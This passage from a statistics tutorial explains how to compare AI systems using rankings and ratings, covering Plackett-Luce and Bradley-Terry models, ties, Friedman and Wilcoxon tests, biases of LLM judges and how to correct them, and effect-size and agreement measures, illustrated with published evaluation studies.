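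The model can also handle two kinds of incomplete rankings, and the analyst has to know which kind the data contain. In the first, a rater sees and ranks only some of the systems, such as three of eight, so the ranking gives no information about the other five. In the second, a rater sees all eight but lists only a top three, which places the other five below them. PlackettLuce accepts only the first kind, and some other R packages accept only the second.

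### When the other systems affect the odds

Both models assume that the odds of choosing one system over another don't depend on which other systems are available. This assumption, *Luce's choice axiom*, can fail when some systems resemble each other.

Suppose systems L1 and L2 write nearly identical long answers and system S writes short ones. Half of the raters prefer short answers and rank S first, the other half rank S last, and all of them order L1 and L2 at random. When S competes with L1 alone, each wins half the time. When L2 joins, S still comes first half the time, but L1 comes first only a quarter of the time, because L2 takes half of its first places. The odds of ranking S first rather than L1 therefore rise from 1 to 2.

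A Plackett-Luce model fitted to many such rankings would give S a worth of 0.78, compared with 1 for each of the others. The model would predict that S comes first 28% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. With enough raters, S would also come out significantly worse, although exactly half of the raters prefer it to either rival. The Friedman test would usually find no difference, since all three expected ranks are 2. Counting first and last places would show that the raters are split, which neither result does.

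### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. Davidson's extension adds a third outcome, and the probabilities of the three are in the proportions

$$i \text{ wins}: \alpha_i \qquad j \text{ wins}: \alpha_j \qquad \text{tie}: \delta\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}$$

where $\delta$ describes how common ties are. Two equally good systems tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$, and ties become rarer as the systems move apart. Among the comparisons that don't end in a tie, the Bradley-Terry formula still holds.

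*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the common shortcut of counting a tie as half a win for each side. In a balanced design, this ranks the systems in the same order as Davidson's model but makes them look more alike. With worths of 3 and 1 and $\delta$ = 1, the better system wins 52% of comparisons, loses 17% and ties 30%. Splitting the ties gives it 67% of the points, which implies odds of about 2 instead of 3.

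A tie may also depend more on the question than on the systems, since two chatbots of very different ability can both answer an easy question perfectly. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that a tie means two models are equally good, and recommends that rating systems account for the question's properties.

### Differences between raters

Leniency drops out of a choice between two systems, but raters can still prefer different systems. A mixed version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each rater *r* a random deviation $c_{ri}$ for each system:

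$$\log\frac{P_r(i \succ j)}{P_r(j \succ i)} = \log\alpha_i - \log\alpha_j + c_{ri} - c_{rj}$$

These deviations serve the same purpose as random slopes in a model for ratings. A model can also give each group of raters its own worths. Turner and colleagues describe trees, which split the raters by known characteristics such as age, and mixture models, which infer the groups from the rankings. Two groups would describe the raters well in the example with S, L1 and L2.

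Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used known groups on a large scale. Their HUMAINE study compared 28 language models using 23,404 participants in the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, the research-recruitment company where they work. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or a tie on four aspects and overall. An earlier version of the paper had 21,352 participants and 27 models, so sources give different figures.

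No participant saw all 28 models, so a Friedman test was impossible. An algorithm picked pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, so strong models tended to meet strong opponents, and raw win rates would have been misleading. Petrova and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of Davidson's model that adjusted for participants' age group, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted the results to match census data.

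Ties made up 65% of the judgments on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of those on the overall winner. If all the models were equal, these rates would correspond to $\delta$ values of about 3.7 and 0.22. The models may be similar in safety, but Petrova and colleagues also suggest that conversations on topics that participants choose rarely test safety.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK, but among those aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. The demographic samples were of similar size, so chance should have moved the ranks by roughly similar amounts in all three comparisons and is unlikely to explain the larger shift with age.

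When many models are close together, a very small shift in preference can change their ranks. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how individuals judge, but that slight preferences shared by a whole group can still move a model several places. Some people took part more than once, and the published statistical model has no term for the individual participant, so its intervals may be a little too narrow.

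### Ratings and choices from the same experts

For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected pairwise choices and ratings from the same 28 professional creatives, who judged AI-generated web pages, apps, images and videos at three stages of work, from first ideas to final corrections. They compared four models in each of five fields. For every prompt, the evaluator chose between the outputs in all six pairs, then rated each output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and ran Friedman tests on the ratings.

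The two methods usually produced the same winner. Overall pairwise win rates are available for 12 combinations of field and stage. In ten of them, the model with the highest average rating also won the most comparisons, and in another it tied for the most wins. The two methods gave the same order for all four models in only six combinations.

The ratings and pairwise choices agreed less where the ratings were close. For landing pages at the second stage, the average ratings ranged only from 3.71 to 3.91, and the Friedman test gave p = 0.37. But in the pairwise choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 69% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex 37%. Side-by-side comparison may have brought out real differences or exaggerated trivial ones, and we can't tell which from these data.

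A second set of "win rates" in the study needs care. Pairwise win rates must average 50%, but these add up to 100% across the four models, so they are probably the share of times each model came first. The difference matters for brand images at the first stage:

| Model | Average rating | Pairwise win rate | Probable share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 4.16 | 63% | 33% |
| Flux 2 Max | 3.74 | 50% | 17% |
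| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 3.52 | 49% | 38% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 3.32 | 38% | 12% |

If this reading is right, Gemini came first most often but won only half of its comparisons, so it must also have placed low quite often. A Plackett-Luce model with worths that match the pairwise win rates would put it first only about 23% of the time. When raters disagree about a system in this way, their combined rankings violate Luce's axiom, and a single worth for that system doesn't show the disagreement.

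### A permutation test, a bootstrap and Holm's correction

Researchers can follow the same two stages with a Bradley-Terry model as with Friedman and Wilcoxon tests. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed, energy use and peak memory of code written by 13 language models in seven programming languages. Its main set has 99 programming problems, and each block, or "cell", is one problem in one language. Within a cell, each pair of models with correct solutions forms a "duel", won by the model whose program is faster or uses less energy or memory. If the difference is within the measurement noise, each model gets half a win.

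The analysis of each metric goes as follows:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the duels.
2. Shuffle which model produced which solution within each cell, refit, and repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the models' worths spread at least as much as in the real data.
3. Draw 10,000 *bootstrap* samples, which are new data sets of the same size made by drawing whole problems at random with replacement. Refit the model to each one.
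4. Use the variation between these fits as the standard error of the gap between two models, test all 78 pairs, and apply Holm's correction.

Step 2 replaces the Friedman test and has the same null hypothesis. Steps 3 and 4 replace the Wilcoxon tests. For speed on the 99 problems, the shuffle test gave p < 0.001 and 42 of the 78 pairs differed significantly. For peak memory, the shuffle test gave p = 0.09 and no pair differed significantly.

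Drawing whole problems matters because a model's solutions to one problem in seven languages are linked. When Rua and colleagues drew single cells instead, 53 pairs differed in speed, so 11 findings depended on treating linked results as independent. Their shuffle test has the same weakness because it shuffles each cell separately. It would be safer to shuffle the models the same way across all seven languages of a problem. The weakness could hardly change the clearest results, but it casts some doubt on a p-value of 0.02 for peak memory in a second set of only ten problems.

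Like tests on mean ranks, the pairwise tests depend on which other models take part, because each model's worth is estimated from its duels with every opponent. They also have little power when a model has few duels. For example, GPT-5.4 mini solved only 24 of the 70 cells and had few duels on speed, so it counts as a joint leader in speed on the ten-problem set despite a win probability of 31%.

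### Turning ranks into a probability of superiority

Kumar and colleagues used a simpler method to analyze rankings of advice from two language models and two Reddit users. For each participant and source, they divided the number of wins by the total number of wins and losses, and called the average of these proportions the *probability of superiority*. They compared sources with paired *t*-tests.

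The measure is easy to understand, but it contains the same information as the mean rank. A system ranked *r*th out of *k* wins *k* − *r* of its *k* − 1 comparisons, so

$$\text{probability of superiority} = \frac{k - \text{mean rank}}{k-1}$$

In the worked data this gives 0.94 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.06 for C. A paired *t*-test on these values gives the same result as one on the ranks. Each of the 161 participants ranked the answers to two posts, so averaging within participants was sound.

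The name can be misleading, however, because A's 0.94 is its average over B and C, while its probability of beating B is 0.875. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 likewise depends partly on how many Reddit comments each participant placed between them. A sign test on the number of participants who preferred each model would compare the two directly.

### When a Friedman test is enough

The Friedman test is enough when every rater ranks every system, the rankings are independent, and the researcher wants to know only whether some systems tend to place higher. An example is eight raters who each rank three chatbots once. The researcher can then compute an exact p-value without assuming Luce's axiom, and can compare pairs of chatbots using sign tests with Holm's correction.

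A model is necessary when raters see different subsets of the systems, as in HUMAINE, or when the researcher wants to estimate how preferences vary with a rater's age or the type of question. A model is also better for predicting how often one system would beat another when the two have rarely been compared directly, provided that the odds between them don't depend on which other systems are being compared.

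## Language models as raters

Many studies now replace some or all human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the systems' outputs, and run the same Friedman and Wilcoxon tests on its scores. A significant result shows that the judge's scores differ between systems, but it doesn't show that people's scores would, which is usually what the researcher wants to know.

### Why more items don't help

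A judge's leniency cancels in a comparison between systems, just as a person's does. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel if one system writes longer answers than the rest. Write the judge's score for system *s* on item *i* as

$$J_{si} = H_{si} + b_s + e_{si}$$

where $H_{si}$ is the human score, $b_s$ is the judge's average error for that system and $e_{si}$ is noise. The average difference between A and B then estimates the human difference plus $b_A - b_B$. Adding items reduces the noise and leaves the bias as it was.

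Suppose people rate A and B equally on average, but the judge's scores for A are higher by a tenth of the standard deviation of the per-item differences. A paired test at the 5% level will be significant 17% of the time with 100 items, 52% with 400 and 98% with 1,600.

Repeated calls to the same model don't add independent raters, because they share the model's bias. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, each of four judges scored every transcript three times, and the paper describes these scores as repeated outputs rather than independent raters. An analyst should average each judge's three scores for a transcript, as with one person who scores the same answer three times.

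The prompt can cause some of the bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of accepted and rejected examples shown to the judge. Mostly accepted examples raised the reported accuracy on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, by 26.8 percentage points, while mostly rejected examples left the judge close to the human consensus. A judge that accepts too many answers can also hide differences between systems. If it accepts every right answer and 60% of wrong ones, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 60% score 92% and 84%.

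### High agreement doesn't rule out bias

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human ratings on a sample of items. Arawjo, whose comparison of correction methods appears in an earlier section, also tested this defence. In the simulated studies the human scores had no true difference between systems, and the judge made errors that researchers have documented in real ones, such as favouring one system, favouring longer answers or avoiding the ends of the scale. The main set of simulations covered 2,046 scenarios for each of nine tests, with 200 simulated studies per scenario. A second set used real judges' scores. These are the average false-positive rates at the 5% level for three of the tests, with and without a correction explained below:

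| Test | Simulated judges, raw | Simulated judges, corrected | Real judges, raw | Real judges, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired *t*-test | 15.4% | 5.3% | 78.8% | 5.3% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 15.6% | 4.4% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| Friedman | 17.2% | 5.1% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The raw rates for real judges are not typical of published studies, because most researchers use one judge for all systems. Arawjo created a comparison with no true difference by giving each "system" the same items and human ratings but scores from a different judge, so the test picked up any difference between two judges. The simulated averages depend on the mix of scenarios, which included unbiased judges and some judges so noisy that the noise hid their bias.

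Surprisingly, for ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", and returned to 5% only above 0.99. This held for most of the agreement measures Arawjo tried, including quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human. Higher agreement (Cohen's kappa) reduced the risk only for yes/no verdicts, and even then the false-positive rate could be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

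Suppose people rate two systems on 200 questions, and the differences between their ratings of the two systems have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the language model judge rates one system 0.2 higher than the other.

| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Correlation with the human differences | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 52% |
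| 0.5 | 0.89 | 72% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 81% |

If two judges have the same bias, the more precise one agrees better with people, but its bias is more likely to produce a misleading test result because there is less random error to hide it. A constant shift in scores doesn't affect correlations, and a small one barely changes measures of absolute agreement. For example, shifting every score by 0.3 standard deviations lowers a perfect quadratic-weighted kappa only to 0.96. Precision isn't a fault in a judge, but high agreement doesn't show whether the bias is small enough to ignore.

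### A false finding from a validated judge

Arawjo also gives an example that uses 860 real essays, written on four topics by students learning English. In the invented scenario, a researcher wants to know whether writing quality differs between topics and has six language models from six providers score every essay. Two people rate 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic. Their agreement with the models' average score is 0.66 (quadratic-weighted kappa), which counts as "substantial".

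Each student wrote on one topic, so the researcher uses tests for independent groups. The Kruskal-Wallis test on the judges' scores gives p = 0.0002, and three of the six pairs of topics differ after Holm's correction. But trained raters' scores for all 860 essays show no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low.

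After correction for the judges' bias, the test gives p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays for human rating, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding in 3.7% of them. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were similar, so the example shows that the problem can happen, not how often it does. The corrected p-value is weak evidence that the topics are equal, because the correction mainly widened the uncertainty and barely changed the estimated differences; the trained raters' 860 scores are much better evidence.

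### Prediction-powered inference

The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For the average difference between two systems, it works like this:

1. The judge scores both systems on every item, and the analyst averages the differences.
2. The analyst picks some of the items at random, and people score both systems on those.
3. On these items, the analyst subtracts the judge's difference from the human difference and averages the results.
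4. The analyst adds this average gap to the judge's average from step 1.

With *m* human-rated items, and $H_j$ and $J_j$ now standing for the human and judge differences on item *j*, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(H_j - J_j)$$

Suppose a judge scores A 0.30 points higher than B on average across 200 questions. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the average difference is 0.34 for the judge and 0.10 for human raters, so the human difference minus the judge's is −0.24. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06.

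Subtracting the gap of 0.24 from the judge's result adds the gap's uncertainty, so keeping the raw judge scores' standard error of 0.07 would make the result look far more certain than it is. If the human and judge differences each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.7, the corrected standard error is 0.13, compared with 0.16 for the 40 human ratings alone. A's lead therefore falls from more than four standard errors to less than half of one.

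*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes/no verdicts, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human ratings measure the judge's systematic error, and that each extra item that only the judge scores reduces the variance without adding bias.

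A refined version lets the data decide how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar H_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{rest}} - \bar J_{\text{rated}})$$

Here "rated" means the items with human ratings and "rest" means the others. When the weight λ is 0, the judge's ratings have no effect on the estimate. In the example, the judge's average on the other 160 questions is 0.29. With the best weight, 0.56, the estimate is 0.07 and its standard error is 0.12. The weight is uncertain when there are few human ratings, so Arawjo stabilises it by resampling the rated items and adds the weight's uncertainty to the standard error.

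### Correcting the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests

The formula works only for a quantity that the analyst can average item by item, but an item's signed rank depends on all the other items. Arawjo therefore corrects a closely related quantity for the Wilcoxon test: the probability that the average of two randomly chosen differences is above zero, minus one half. In the worked data, 33 of the 36 averages of the differences between A and B were positive, so the quantity is 33/36 − 1/2 = 0.42.

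The analyst calculates this quantity using the formula with λ, which combines the human differences on the rated items, the judge's differences on the same items, and the judge's differences on the rest. The analyst then divides the result by its standard error and compares the ratio with a *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The Friedman test is easier to correct because it ranks the systems within each item, and leaving out other items doesn't change those ranks. If a system's mean rank is 2.0 in the human ratings, 1.6 in the judge's scores for the same items and 1.5 in the judge's scores for the other items, a weight of 0.6 gives a corrected mean rank of 2.0 + 0.6 × (1.5 − 1.6) = 1.94. An F statistic similar to Iman and Davenport's then tests whether the corrected mean ranks differ. Its second degrees of freedom are (*m* − 1)(*k* − 1), so items without human ratings don't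 add to them.

Both tests need human ratings of every system on the same randomly chosen items. People often check only the answers that look suspicious. In the simulations, this raised the Friedman test's false-positive rate to 59% in the worst scenario and the Wilcoxon test's to 18%. Adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the rated items also invalidates the correction, because the judge's error will then be smaller on those items than on the rest.

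The corrected result still depends on who provided the human ratings. If one author provided them all, the correction replaces the judge's bias with that author's.

### How good the judge has to be

Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human-rated items per system, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The benefit of adding the judge depends on the squared correlation ρ² between judge and human. With *N* items in total, the corrected analysis is worth about as much as

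$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

human-rated items. With 30 rated items out of 300 and ρ² = 0.4, this is 47, so the judge's scores are worth 17 more human-rated items. Even an unlimited number of judged items would bring the total only to 50. Arawjo suggests 0.4 as the minimum for a worthwhile judge and regards one below 0.2 as too poor to use.

Some judges agree only weakly with people. In Arawjo's real data, the correlation between judges and people was 0.82 for app reviews but only 0.24 for votes between chatbots and 0.22 for translation quality. Squared, the last two are about 0.06 and 0.05. These figures pool several mostly small models, and a single visitor's vote is noisy, so a stronger judge and more careful human ratings might agree more closely. But the two weak results come from the tasks most like a comparison of AI systems. Paired tests depend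 on the correlation between the human and judge *differences*. This is often even lower, because people and judges agree on scores partly by recognising the same questions as hard.

### When judges and experts disagree about the order

The counselling study gives a direct comparison of human and automated raters. Fifteen counselling experts and four LLM judges rated 18 Japanese-language sessions between an AI counsellor and a simulated client. There were three counsellors: GPT-4 Turbo with a one-line prompt, GPT-4 Turbo with a structured prompt that required it to reflect the client's words back before asking questions, and Claude 3 Opus with the structured prompt. The averages for overall quality, from 1 to 5, were:

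| Rater | GPT-4 Turbo, one-line prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

The experts rated GPT-4 Turbo much higher with the structured prompt than with the one-line prompt. Three of the four judges reversed this order, which leniency alone can't explain, although Claude Opus 4.8 rated the one-line prompt only 0.06 points higher.

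*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* tested this with an *evaluator-by-condition interaction*, a term that lets the differences between counsellors depend on who is rating. In the ordinal mixed model for overall quality, the likelihood-ratio statistic was 104 on 8 degrees of freedom (p < 0.001), and the interaction was also significant for the other four outcomes. The study relied mainly on linear models, which have no term linking one judge's three runs on the same transcript, so their p-values are probably too small. For overall quality, though, p would stay below 0.001 even if the linear model's statistic of 83 were divided by three.

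The judges' consistency did not show whether they agreed with the experts. Fable 5's repeated scores for overall quality had a reliability of 0.81, where 1 means identical scores, yet it reversed the experts' order. The experts agreed far less with each other, with a reliability of 0.25 for a single expert. Averaging the ratings of eight to ten experts per transcript helps, but the single-expert reliability was only 0.03 for how well the counsellor handled the client's arguments against change. Human ratings that inconsistent are a poor standard for correcting a judge.

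### Locating a judge's bias with a Rasch model

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for more specific biases. Nine language models answered ten survey questions about each of 70 social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. More than 200 people had already rated each comment. If *Y* is the answer that rater *r* gives to survey question *q* about comment *c*, the model sets the log-odds of category *k* rather than the one below it at

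$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=k-1)} = h_c - d_q - s_r - t_k - g_{qr}$$

Here $h_c$ is the comment's hatefulness, $d_q$ the difficulty of the survey question, $s_r$ the rater's severity and $t_k$ the threshold for category $k$. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed $h_c$ and $d_q$ at values estimated from human ratings, so the other terms measure how the language models differ from human raters. The interaction $g_{qr}$ is rater $r$'s extra severity on question $q$.

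All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they flagged content more readily. Of the 90 interactions, 30 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about five expected by chance. All nine models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the survey questions made four models significantly less likely to choose a more hateful category.

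A judge's severity on one survey question matters less when comparing AI systems, because it affects every system. Another analysis in the same study let severity depend on the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 interactions were significant. This is closer to the problem in comparing AI systems, where a judge whose severity depends on which system wrote the answer would bias the comparison.

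### What only human ratings can fix

With several judges, the random slopes in a mixed model show how much the judges disagree about the systems, but not what bias they all share. If every judge favours long answers, that preference raises the estimated effect of the wordier system, because judge scores alone can't separate the shared bias from the difference human raters would find.

In the counselling study, averaging the four judges' ratings gives GPT-4 Turbo 4.45 with the one-line prompt and 4.25 with the structured one, whereas the experts rated it higher with the structured prompt. A fifth judge with similar biases would only make the wrong order look more certain. Adding the experts' ratings to the model exposed the disagreement.

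A researcher who suspects a particular bias can include a covariate such as answer length. Human ratings of a random sample can correct for bias even if nobody has identified its cause. Arawjo demonstrates this with simulated scores for feedback on 60 practice job interviews. A new prompt improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge gave higher scores to longer text. The difference in the judge's raw scores was −0.08 points, although its agreement with a person was 0.83. With human ratings for 15 of the interviews, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), and the analysis did not use length.

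## Effect sizes, agreement and reporting

A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of blocks, so a trivial difference can have a very small p-value. It also doesn't show whether the raters agreed. Researchers need separate measures of effect size and agreement.

### Effect sizes for a pair of systems

The *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation* uses the two rank sums from the signed-rank test:

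$$r_{rb} = \frac{R_+ - R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

For A and B in the worked data, the rank sums are 33 and 3, so the correlation is 30/36 = 0.83. *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* (2025) explains it as the proportion of favourable evidence minus the proportion of unfavourable evidence, here 92% minus 8%. The correlation is 0.89 for B and C. It is 1 for A and C because all eight raters preferred A to C.

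Many papers instead report *r* = *Z*/√*n*, where *Z* is the standardized test statistic. For A and B, *Z* is (33 − 18)/7.14 = 2.10. Definitions of *n* vary. The R function in rcompanion's *r effect size for Wilcoxon two-sample paired signed-rank test* uses the number of pairs, leaving out ties by default. It can also use the total number of scores, which is twice as large.

| Pair | Rank-biserial | *r*, 8 pairs | *r*, 16 scores | Raters preferring the first |
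|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 7 of 8 |
| B − C | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 7 of 8 |
| A − C | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 8 of 8 |

Without ties, *r* is the rank-biserial correlation multiplied by a constant (0.89 for eight pairs, approaching 0.87 in large samples), so it adds no information and stays below 1 even when the raters are unanimous.

Two studies with 33 questions each show how much *r* depends on which questions *n* includes. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok on dental questions in Turkish. It reports *r* = 0.89 for Gemini against Grok on actionability, meaning how clearly an answer tells patients what to do. This *r* was calculated using only the questions on which the two scores differed, and the published p-value implies there were about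 12. With all 33 questions, *r* would be 0.54. *ChatGPT’s and Claude’s responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* (Keles, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) counted all 33 questions, and its *r* for comprehensibility is also 0.54.

The rank-biserial correlation has a similar problem with ties. It is 1 for Gemini and Grok because Gemini won all 12 untied questions, even though the other 21 were ties. Mangiafico's *Matched-pairs rank biserial correlation coefficient* offers Wilcoxon's and Pratt's treatments of zero differences, and a third that keeps them. These give 0.83, 0.68 and 0.59 in the 12-question example from the Wilcoxon section.

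Ispir and colleagues also report a 95% bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000 for the correlation of 1. The interval has no width because resampling data that contain only wins and ties for Gemini cannot produce a loss. Mangiafico warns that bootstrap intervals may be unreliable near the extremes. With 12 wins out of 12, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true win rate extends down to 74%.

The *probability of superiority*, which Kumar and colleagues averaged over a system's rivals, is the easiest measure to understand for a single pair. For A and B it is 7/8 = 0.875. Analysts can leave out ties or count each as half a win, and *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* cites a recommendation to report both results. For Gemini and Grok, leaving out ties would give 100%, and counting each as half a win would give 68%.

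The name has other meanings. *Non Parametric Effect Sizes* uses it for a transformation of the rank-biserial correlation, which gives 33/36 = 0.92 for A and B. Vargha and Delaney's version compares every score for A with every score for B, including scores from different raters, and gives only 46/64 = 0.72, because a severe rater's score for A often falls below a lenient rater's score for B. A paper should therefore define the version it reports.

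None of these measures shows how many points separate the systems. The rank-biserial correlation would still be 1 if every rater scored A just one point above C. Labels such as "large" don't help much either. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* calls them heuristics and lists different thresholds for *r* (0.5) and the rank-biserial correlation (0.43).

### Equal medians and a significant difference

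The *Hodges-Lehmann difference*, the pseudomedian from the Wilcoxon section, measures the difference between two systems in points. It is 6.25 points for A and B, 7.25 for B and C (96% interval 1.5 to 11) and 12.25 for A and C (8.5 to 18).

The Hodges-Lehmann difference is particularly useful when two systems have the same median rating. Keles and colleagues had three cardiovascular surgeons rate answers from ChatGPT and Claude from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The first surgeon's median rating for comprehensibility was 4 for both, but the signed-rank test gave an uncorrected p-value of 0.013. The Hodges-Lehmann difference was half a point in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.

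A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose two systems answer the same five questions, and one gets ratings of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 while the other gets 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both medians are 4, but the first system is one point ahead on three questions and tied on two. Averaging every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, gives three 0s, six 0.5s and six 1s. The median of these 15 averages, the Hodges-Lehmann difference, is 0.5.

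The surgeon's interval touches zero although the test is significant, probably because the interval includes the tied questions, which the test dropped, and its endpoints can change only in half-point steps.

### Large samples make small differences significant

In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025), 18 language models graded 6,081 student answers to programming questions as 0, 0.5 or 1. The Friedman statistic was 10,630, and 146 of the 153 pairs of models differed significantly in Conover's test with Holm's correction. But Kendall's W was only 10,630/(6,081 × 17) = 0.10, so the order of the models varied greatly from one answer to the next.

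Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, used the three grades in almost the same proportions. Their average grades, 0.423 and 0.434, differed by only about one point out of 100, but the difference was still significant. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had even closer averages, 0.511 and 0.515, but GPT-4o mini gave half marks about three times as often, which the averages alone don't show.

Jukiewicz describes the seven pairs of models without a significant difference as having comparable "evaluation quality". But the scores are the grades the models gave, so they measure how strict a model is, not how well it grades, and two equally strict models could fail different students.

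### Agreement on order and agreement on scores

Kendall's W concerns only the order of the systems and ignores whether raters give similar scores. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) for absolute agreement does take that into account. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{things rated}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{things rated}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

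In the worked data, the estimated variances are 39.4 for systems, 54.6 for raters' leniency and 16.5 for error. The ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 0.36, which researchers usually call poor, although W is 0.77. Leaving the rater variance out of the denominator gives the ICC for *consistency*, 0.71. The two ICCs differ only because of leniency, which cancels when the same raters compare the systems. All these estimates are rough because there are only three systems. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer* (2016) likewise notes that, in scoring exam answers, absolute agreement is stricter than necessary when the aim is only to compare group averages.

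*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles missing scores and different types of scale. Like the ICC, it falls when the answers are all of similar quality, because there is little variation for raters to agree about. In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, pairs of experts rated answers in several languages. Their total scores differed less for Japanese (0.62 points on average) than for English (2.26 points), yet alpha was lower for Japanese (0.49) than for English (0.86). Researchers should therefore report the typical gap between raters alongside the coefficient, especially when most answers get top marks.

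The dental study found clear differences between chatbots despite poor agreement between raters. For overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, the Friedman test gave p < 0.001. The ICC was 0.15 for a single rater and 0.35 for the average of all three. Ispir and colleagues explain that the Friedman test is based on relative scores and the ICC on absolute ones.

Averaging over questions is another reason the panel can be unreliable about a single answer and still detect a difference between chatbots. The ICC describes how well the evaluators' scores distinguish 132 individual answers, whereas the test compares chatbots over 33 questions, which averages out much of the noise. Gemini averaged 4.07 and Grok 3.71. Even if their scores were uncorrelated across questions, the standard error of that 0.36-point gap would be only about 0.08.

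Averaging over questions does not remove an evaluator's preference for one chatbot. The study had no formal procedure for hiding which chatbot wrote each answer, so such preferences could have affected the result. The absolute ICC can't distinguish them from harmless leniency towards all the chatbots, but a table of each evaluator's average score for each chatbot would show whether all three evaluators favoured the same ones. The study's W of 0.25 can't show this because its blocks are questions, so it measures agreement between questions, rather than between evaluators, on the order of the chatbots.

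### A non-significant test doesn't show that raters agree

Ünyılmaz (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models*, asked five chatbots 12 questions about Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer. Two orthopaedic oncologists scored the 60 answers from 1 to 4. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two independent groups, found no significant difference between the two raters' scores (p = 0.293), and Ünyılmaz takes this as confirming strong agreement. The methods section also includes a plan to use Cohen's kappa, which does measure agreement, but the paper reports no value for it.

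A non-significant Mann-Whitney test doesn't show that two raters agree, because the test compares their scores without matching them by answer. Suppose each rater gives 30 answers a 2 and the other 30 a 3, but every answer that gets a 2 from one rater gets a 3 from the other. The raters never agree, yet p = 1 because their scores have the same distribution. Having fewer answers also makes a non-significant result more likely, so treating that result as evidence of agreement would favor smaller studies.

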